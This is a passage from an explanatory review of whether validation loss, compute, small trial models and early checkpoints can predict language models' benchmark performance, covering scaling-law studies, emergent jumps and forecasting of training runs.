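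Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared these results with those of a second group, Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tasks that both groups had used. On three of the tasks, scores followed visibly different trends in the two setups, even though the loss was measured on the same text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in the first group's results but followed a clean curve in the second's. The groups had used different model designs and prompts, and the first had offered fewer answer choices. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, both trends were upward but differed in shape and noise.

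In the third case, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded another shared task from their analysis because the software used by the first group contained wrong answer keys.

### When the training data stay the same

The best evidence that loss does predict ability comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who used more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one part of the training recipe at a time, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. For the curve they used a shifted power law,

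L_test = K·(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

L_val is the loss on general text, and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. E_val and E_test are the lowest values these losses can reach with the given training data.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, moved it only slightly. Model size, the length of text that the model processes at once, and the optimiser settings had almost no effect. Even switching from Llama to Mamba made little difference, although Llama uses all the earlier tokens directly and Mamba uses a running summary of them. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

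| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and on C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.74. The two model designs differ by at most 0.16 when trained on the same data. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text, yet they do worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

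Models that agree on average can still differ on single tasks. The two FineWeb-Edu models have the same loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, 2.90, but their losses on one set of school science questions are 5.73 and 5.27. The outcome measured here is also loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. One Mamba model followed the curve on a harder set of science questions but never scored above chance.

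Qin and colleagues extend the finding to benchmark scores. They trained models on fresh text from one corpus, on several passes over the same text, or on fresh text mixed with paraphrases written by another language model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against the loss on held-out text, the runs from every strategy and model size fell on a single curve. The same was true of the average bits per byte on harder benchmarks, where models this small score near chance. The paraphrases had quite different styles, such as tables and lists of questions and answers, so the relationship held despite some change in the training data. But all the text came from the same documents, and averages over several benchmarks can be smooth even when scores on individual tasks are not.

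### Do these findings conflict?

These studies mostly answer different questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues, held the source of the training data fixed and asked whether different models share one curve from loss to ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether the curve for a given task has a simple shape, and whether it stays the same when the training corpus, the validation text or the test setup changes. Models can share a curve that is too irregular to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same first author as the 39% study, reconciles the findings this way, arguing that models with equal loss on the same data have the same capabilities, even if nobody could have predicted them.

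The evidence suggests that validation loss usually predicts test performance in the same way when developers change only the model's size, and often when they change its design. This relationship fails when they change the training data substantially, and it can fail when they change how they run the test. If they change the validation text, the loss measures something different, so the old relationship no longer applies.

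Even when losses are comparable, a developer whose new run reaches a lower loss than any earlier one has to extrapolate. Judging by the 39% figure, a simple formula will often be wrong. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that irregular patterns were still common when the training and validation data were held fixed, so mixing different corpora doesn't explain the low figure.

Training data can also change within a run. Switching to selected text in midtraining can move a model onto a different curve, which may be why the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on how-to procedures rose sharply at that stage.

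### Equal loss with unequal ability

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) show in *Capability Salience Vector* that changing only the proportions of the training data can break the relation between compute and scores. They trained two series of models with the same design on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. The researchers also found publicly available models with the same average loss on text from the tests but different scores. They propose a proxy that gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a given ability, one of several token-level proxies of this kind.

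A model's design can also affect how well loss predicts its scores. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel parts, called experts, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that loss predicted scores on language understanding and world knowledge however small the share of active experts. But *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that, beyond a certain size, adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss while performance on mathematical reasoning got worse. A developer who had fitted the relation between loss and mathematics scores on models with few experts would therefore overestimate the score of a model with many. One possible explanation is that extra experts help a model store facts, whereas reasoning depends more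 on computation per token.

The clearest example of training loss failing to predict ability with a fixed corpus comes from chemistry. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as strings of symbols. They then tested how well the models helped predict 36 molecular properties, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by fitting a linear probe (a simple linear formula) to its internal values.

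Making the model larger lowered the loss and generally improved the predictions. Training one small model for longer on the same corpus also kept lowering the loss, but results after fine-tuning soon stopped improving and linear-probe results tended to get worse. Across checkpoints, a lower loss went with worse linear-probe results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Performance peaked before the model had finished one pass through its training data. The loss on the test molecules fell too, so unfamiliar molecules do not explain this pattern.

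This is a failure of surrogacy because the same fall in loss had different effects depending on whether it came from a larger model or longer training. It does not refute the findings on ordinary text. The chemical models learned a different task than assistants do, and the model in the longer-training experiment had fewer than 5 million parameters. Qin and colleagues also repeated their training text, but their runs stayed on one curve.

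### Predicting scores directly from compute

The alternative is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit scores to compute with

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is the score rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. If α is 0.3 and Q is 37% at some level of compute, then Q is 2% at a hundredth of that compute, 14% at a tenth, 61% at ten times and 78% at a hundred times. The formula can therefore produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

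Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter for this test. They fitted the formula on the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct forecasts were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Two-step forecasts, which first predicted the loss on correct answers, were off by 4.4 points when the second step used a straight line and by 4.7 when it used an S-shaped curve. The researchers attribute the larger errors of the two-step forecasts to the second step amplifying errors from the first. In a separate comparison covering all twelve benchmarks, the direct forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems.

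These results are better than the 39% might suggest, but they depend on similar conditions. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because including them made the fit less stable. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general tasks, with new constants, but the scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance. A direct forecast therefore also depends on the data staying the same. The tests covered only pretraining, and reinforcement learning can weaken the relation between compute and scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews both direct and two-step methods and concludes that predicting scores reliably is still a challenge.

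Forecasting from compute alone also ignores information about the current run. Two runs can use equal compute even though one trains on 20 billion fresh tokens and the other on 10 billion fresh and 10 billion repeated tokens. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, the second run has in effect 15 billion tokens to learn from, and its loss will be higher. A forecast based only on compute would be the same for both runs. A developer halfway through training can see from the loss that a run is going badly, but not from the planned compute, which was known before the run began.

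### Sudden jumps in scores

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97, the share of fully correct answers, p¹⁰, rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. The score appears to jump even though p improves gradually.

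If the jump comes from the metric, developers can often still predict it. They can measure p on weaker models, extrapolate it, and convert the result into a score. This works only if p keeps improving smoothly and the conversion is right. For example, if errors tend to cluster in the same answers, more answers will be fully correct than p¹⁰ implies.

Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of small models' behaviour, including word length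 and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that chance plays a large part in whether a capability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to do this and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

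The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. Two groups also appeared when they reset the last layers of a language model with 500 million parameters, using 80 seeds, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near zero on MMLU and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Much of this gap reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence of a jump in knowledge. Copies of a larger model trained on the same mixture did not split into two groups.

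*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models of five sizes, each trained with ten seeds. It found that abilities also appeared suddenly within training runs, at random times, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task. The loss can fall smoothly throughout a run, so a developer cannot use it to predict when an ability will appear.

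It is unclear how common sharp jumps in benchmark performance are. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Sun and Wang argue that most of the evidence for jumps comes from a few prominent models.

If a jump in scores comes from the model rather than the metric, a smoother metric will not make it predictable, and the forecast should give a probability for each outcome. Suppose that 30% of runs at a given size learn a skill and score 80, while the rest score 10. The average is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10 = 31, a score that no run gets. A developer who forecasts 31 will have a residual of either +49 or −21, even though 31 is the correct average. To estimate the 30%, the developer would have to train several models at that size, which developers can rarely afford for the largest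 models.

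## Can small models or the start of a training run predict the final result?

Developers can rarely train a very large model more than once, so they use small trial models to make many choices, such as which text to train on. This works if the options rank in the same order at both sizes. Once the large run has started, developers can also forecast its final result from its early checkpoints and its loss curve so far.

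### Ranking 25 training corpora

Checking whether small models predict the best option for a larger model requires training the larger model on every option, including those a developer would have rejected. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide* for 25 corpora that differ in the source of their text and how strictly it was filtered. They trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each size and corpus. This took about 820,000 processor-hours. The slow outcome for each corpus is the average score of its three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

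The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models pick the right winner:

decision accuracy = (pairs where ŷ_A − ŷ_B and y_A − y_B have the same sign) / (all pairs).

Models with 150 million parameters picked the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so they got roughly 60 pairs wrong. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% as much compute as the target model. The measure covers only ranking, and it counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora as heavily as a wrong choice between a good one and a bad one.

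Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several model sizes and extrapolating it to the target. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. This is surprising, because of the two methods, only a fitted trend can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. Presumably errors in the fits cancelled this advantage. Partly trained larger models gave decisions as good as those from fully trained smaller models that had used the same compute.

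Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. For an easy set of school science questions, the researchers could predict the ranking of the corpora with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs used. For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, only checkpoints from the target runs did better than chance. The difference depends partly on how far apart the corpora score and how much the scores vary between seeds. When a 1-billion-parameter model was retrained with different seeds, its scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If two corpora truly differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points, comparing one run of each picks the wrong corpus about 36% of the time. Averaging three runs of each only reduces this to 27%.

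Scoring small models on a continuous measure instead of accuracy can improve predictions. Small models solve almost none of the programming problems in two standard benchmarks, so their accuracy scores barely distinguish the corpora. When the researchers instead ranked the small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. This did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. It also became less useful as the trial models' compute approached the target's, and near that point plain accuracy tended to predict better.

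### When tuning reverses the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, with a formula based on model size, and they used the same settings for every corpus. In a company, a data team typically hands its chosen corpus to a training team, which then tunes the settings for that corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that changing these settings can change which corpus performs better. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on a well-known web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

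They explain this by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the loss on validation text changes by approximately

−η·(g_val · g) + (η²/2)·gᵀHg.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the training text, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how much learning from the corpus also helps on the validation text. The second measures how much of that gain the model loses by taking too large a step. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for corpus A and 0.8 for corpus B, and gᵀHg is 8 for A and 2 for B. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0079 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, B looks better because the loss falls by 0.06 with A and 0.07 with B.

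At a very low learning rate the second term of the formula almost vanishes, so they train the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 corpora and tuned the large model separately for each one, which took more than 20,000 training runs. At standard rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated). At low rates it was above 0.92 for all three designs of small model. A model trained at such a low rate will finish with a higher loss than a well-tuned one, so this method is useful only for ranking.

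König and colleagues cite this work among their evidence that proxy models often predict well across sizes but fail across training recipes. DataDecide's 80% therefore applies to developers who leave the settings fixed when they change the corpus. If they tune the settings instead, the same small-model result can correspond to a different large-model result, which is concept shift. Wang and colleagues' proof that the low-rate remedy works covers only a much simplified kind of model, and they tested it only on targets with at most 1 billion parameters that read their training text once.

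### How many trials a small model needs

Small models are also harder to tune than large ones, which can ruin a fitted trend even when the corpus stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones, with 268-million-parameter models as the final test. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no trend appeared. With 16, the scatter was still too great for a reliable estimate. With 64, the trend was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

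Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At the smaller size, four random tries will all miss that range 72% of the time, and sixteen will all miss it 27% of the time. Four tries at the larger size succeed about as often as sixteen at the smaller. If a developer makes the same small number of tries at every size, the smallest models will look worse than they need to, and the fitted curve will exaggerate the benefit of increasing model size.

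Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at these sizes. If training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would use about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run. Repeating the search for 25 corpora would use as much as about eight such runs.

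Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. Let n be a model's size relative to the smallest model in the experiment, and consider two invented fits:

L₁ = 1.5 + 2.5/n^0.2
L₂ = 2.0 + 2.0/n^0.266.

The two curves never differ by more than 0.02 for n between 1 and 8, so ordinary noise could make either one fit better. But at n = 1,000, the first predicts a loss of 2.13 and the second 2.32. Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs. The fits agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain at unlimited size.

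That uncertainty can affect which design to choose. The researchers compared placing normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a steady range, before or after each block. When they fitted a separate remaining loss for each design, the fits suggested that placing the layers after each block would do better at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed the same remaining loss for both, placing the layers before each block stayed ahead. They preferred placing them before each block because that design was better at the sizes they had measured and much easier to tune. They do not recommend the method for choosing training data, since models trained on different data may have the same loss but different abilities.

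### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each piece of a correct solution that someone else wrote. This gives useful information even when the model can't yet solve the problem. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect problems from the task of interest, with a solution to each from a human expert or a strong language model.
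2. Run the candidate model once over each problem and its solution. At every token of the solution, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
3. At each position t, compute ten statistics m_t. One is whether the expert's actual token is among the model's five most probable tokens, and another is how widely the model spreads its probability.
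4. Average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight different ways, using weights w_t that favour, for example, rare tokens or those where the model is uncertain: Φ = Σ w_t·m_t / Σ w_t.
5. Average over all the problems. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 proxies.

The weights can change which model looks better. Suppose part of a solution reads "so the remainder is", and the statistic is whether the model's most probable token matches the expert's. Model A matches every word except "remainder", while model B matches only "the" and "remainder". Without weights, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.50. If "remainder" has a weight of 0.9 and each of the other words has a weight of 0.2, A scores 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 and B scores 1.1/1.5 = 0.73.

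Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 models from six families on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted a combination of the 80 proxies to the scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then used it to predict the ranking of all 18 models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. Part of this advantage comes from fitting the combined proxy to known benchmark scores, which was not done for the loss. The best single proxy, also chosen using known scores, reached 0.54.

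They then applied the proxies to the DataDecide models. The best proxy measured how often the expert's token was among the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark scores required roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the proxy works, because the best of 80 proxies on one set of corpora may not be the best on another. The DataDecide models also used the same settings for every corpus, so this test doesn't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the settings were tuned for each corpus.

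### Close fits that failed outside the window

A forecast made during training has to extrapolate to later steps. Patel and colleagues tested such forecasts on the pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Using only the first 80,000 steps, they fitted curves that predict a benchmark score from a proxy, the loss or the amount of training. They then compared each curve's prediction with the actual score after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The table gives the errors in percentage points for five of the ten benchmarks and the average for all ten.

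| Benchmark | From the proxy | From the loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the first 80,000 steps well, each explaining more than 90% of the variation in the scores (R² above 0.9). A developer would then have had no reason to distrust the loss curve, but it missed the final score by more than nine points. R² measures how well a curve describes the data it was fitted to, and curves that agree over that range can differ greatly later.

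The proxy had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Loss was most accurate on three (ARC Easy, SocialIQA and PIQA) and compute on two (BoolQ and OpenBookQA). Patel and colleagues call the proxy comparable even where it was less accurate, but this is generous for OpenBookQA, where the proxy was off by almost seven points and compute had no error. All these results come from one training run of one model, so they do not show whether the proxies would work as well for a model of another size or design.

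A developer at step 80,000 also has to forecast the final value of the loss or the proxy. The proxies seem suited to this. In a separate test on the same model, the researchers chose for each task a proxy that followed a simple power law. They fitted the power law to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and extrapolated to the end of training, with an average error of about 3% of the proxy's range.

### Scores that swing between checkpoints

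Some of the errors in the table may be due to chance, since a benchmark score can change noticeably from one checkpoint to the next. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating in all nine task categories except machine translation. Answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training.

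For the largest model, the standard deviation of scores over the last fifth of the checkpoints was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.8 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.5 on mathematics. The average over all categories varied by only 0.6 points, because swings in different categories partly cancel. These figures include any real improvement over that period. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

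Swings of this size can mislead a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their multiple-choice scores vary independently by 2.9 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points above the true level, and a forecast based on it will start that much too high. The persistence forecast has the same weakness when the last value happens to be unusual.

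Nishida and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings in most categories and usually raised the scores a little. Averaging requires no extra training, but the developer then has to use averaged checkpoints throughout, since a rule fitted on them would tend to overestimate the score of a single checkpoint.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

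*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts from early training on 682 real runs. Documented projects supplied 450 of them, split equally among pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Members of the public had uploaded the other 232 to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The study compared 11 language models with conventional forecasting methods. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve and predicted its value at eight later points. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code.

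Curves of loss and reward have different units, so the researchers compared each forecast's average error with that of the persistence forecast on the same run. They took the geometric mean R of these ratios (first within groups of similar runs, then across groups) and defined skill as

S = 1 − R.

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than persistence, and negative for a worse one. Suppose that in one run the loss at the eight later points averages 0.30 below its last observed value, so persistence is off by 0.30, and the forecast is off by 0.09. The ratio is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. In another run in the same group, the forecast is off by 0.24 and persistence by 0.20, so the ratio is 1.2. The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.3 × 1.2) = 0.6, so the skill is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

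| Runs | Best language model | Skill | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards in reinforcement learning | Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs from the public | Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was about a third of that of the persistence forecast, which repeats the last value. Persistence is easy to beat here because loss nearly always falls during training. The best curve-fitting method, using only the curve, did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewards are noisier, so persistence is already a fairly good forecast for them, and some language models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning.

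The public runs were harder mainly because their owners had logged only about 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the documented projects. When Zhao and colleagues removed points from the documented curves to match the public runs and added comparable noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap between the two groups in the smallest error any fitted curve could achieve. Developers can avoid this problem by recording measurements more often.

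Past runs helped only if they resembled the new one. A predictor trained on earlier runs had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same experiment with slightly different settings, but 0.28 when the researchers withheld that experiment. Randomly splitting a refinery's laboratory results causes the same problem, because neighbouring samples make the test too easy. Adding training data, mostly from pretraining runs, made one small language model worse at predicting reinforcement learning results. Its skill fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as the researchers enlarged its training set from 918 runs to 8,727.

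Looking up similar cases worked better. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three most similar past runs from an archive of 1,726 reduced its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. When the archive held only 17 runs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. As with the just-in-time soft sensors, the method depends on having a similar case in the archive.

No method reliably warned of runs that were about to fail. The researchers tested the methods on 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. If 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, a developer who acted on those alarms would stop about 4 of them, along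 with 18 healthy ones. One simple threshold did better, but it used the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures.

Forecasts can still help choose which runs to continue, because an error that affects all runs equally doesn't change their order. In ten pretraining experiments with several runs each, the researchers continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best run's was within 1% of the experiment's range of losses. Matching this result by keeping the runs that were ahead 20% of the way through training would have required continuing a quarter to half of all runs. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing runs by the model's forecasts worked no better than keeping those that were ahead.

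### A change that had not yet taken effect

Zhao and colleagues also tested a case where the observed part of the curve could not show the effect of a later change. They trained 72 small models with 124 million parameters each. In half of them, a change to the code froze the embeddings, the part of the model that turns each token into numbers, from step 150 onwards. The forecasters saw measurements only from the first 20% of training, before the freeze began.

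The researchers formed 36 pairs of runs that differed only in this change and asked which run would end with the lower loss. The run that was ahead at the 20% mark finished with the lower loss 46% of the time, so picking it was about as good as guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which received a description of the change, were right in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

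The 36 correct answers are less impressive than they seem because every pair contained the same change, in which part of the model stops learning. A forecaster only had to judge once that this makes a model do worse. The researchers also varied the length of the cooldown, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Those 33 pairs were harder to judge, and Claude Opus 5 was right in 73% of them, compared with 45% for picking the leader.

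Still, a written description supplied information that curve fitting could not have. At the mining thickener, a language model's reading of the logs added almost nothing to the correction of hidden shifts, probably in part because the logs gave only indirect clues to what had changed, whereas here the researchers stated the change outright. A developer who doesn't know that something in the run has changed can't give the forecaster such a description.

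## What happens to a fitted trend when the way models are built changes?

A developer forecasting the end of a training run has to extrapolate over only a few weeks of training with a known method. Forecasts about the next generations of models reach years ahead, and developers change their methods in that time. A trend that fits every model so far may have the wrong shape beyond the data, and a new method can also change the relationship the trend describes.

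### Three curves through the same points

Suppose four models that used 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute have error rates of about 80%, 74%, 69% and 65% on a test. Three formulas fit these points:

Straight line: y = 80·x^(−0.1)
Saturating curve: y = 50 + 30·x^(−1/3)
Broken power law: y = 80·x^(−0.1) · (1 + (x/50)⁵)^(−0.1)

The first is a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The second levels off at an error rate of 50%. The third follows the straight line until about 50 units of compute and then falls much more steeply.

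| Compute | Straight line | Saturating curve | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 56.5% | 35.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 53.0% | 9.0% |

Within the range of the data, the curves differ by less than one point, which is within the noise of many benchmarks. At 1,000 units, their forecasts range from 9% to 53%. More runs between 1 and 8 units could eventually rule out either the straight line or the saturating curve, but they could not distinguish the straight line from the broken power law, because those two differ by less than a thousandth of a point in that range.

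Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the general form of the third formula. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the limit that y approaches at unlimited scale, b sets the overall level and c₀ is the first slope. The slope changes by c₁ around x = d, and a smaller f makes this break sharper. This formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 75% of 20 language tasks, and the runner-up was best on 10%. But in most of these tests, the points used for fitting already included the region around a break.

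Caballero and colleagues also examined how early a forecaster could predict a sharp break. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. To extrapolate the curve accurately, they needed some runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points that reached at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the break occurred.

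According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for fitting scaling laws give a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Fitting several formulas and reporting how far they disagree would at least reveal the problem in the table, but it would not account for a change in training method. The break in a broken power law occurs at a particular scale, whereas a new method can move models of every size onto a different curve.

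### Training compute as a predictor

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for pretraining if the pattern had continued. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the exact figures. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

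Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training would match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. The estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark.

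When the way models are built changes, a forecast from compute alone can get even the direction of change wrong. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the last model scored 50. The old formula predicts 47 for a successor with half the compute. If new post-training for reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in compute, the successor scores 57. This is concept shift, because the same compute now goes with a higher score. Adding 10 points to every forecast would correct the error on this benchmark, but probably not on others, where reasoning may help more or less.

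A formula based on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when answering. A reasoning model often does better on hard problems if it can write more before answering, so one trained model can have several scores, but the formula predicts only one.

What counts as training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it. The total also depends on whether experiments are counted. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 once experiments are included.

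The older relation between pretraining compute and performance may still hold where the method is unchanged. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, he found that it performed at least as well as the trend predicted. GPT-4.5 was therefore consistent with the pretraining trend, but other developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

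Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again, citing an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months at that rate, and further increases would require a larger total budget. Compute might then predict performance again, but the fitted constants would be different.

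### Observational scaling laws

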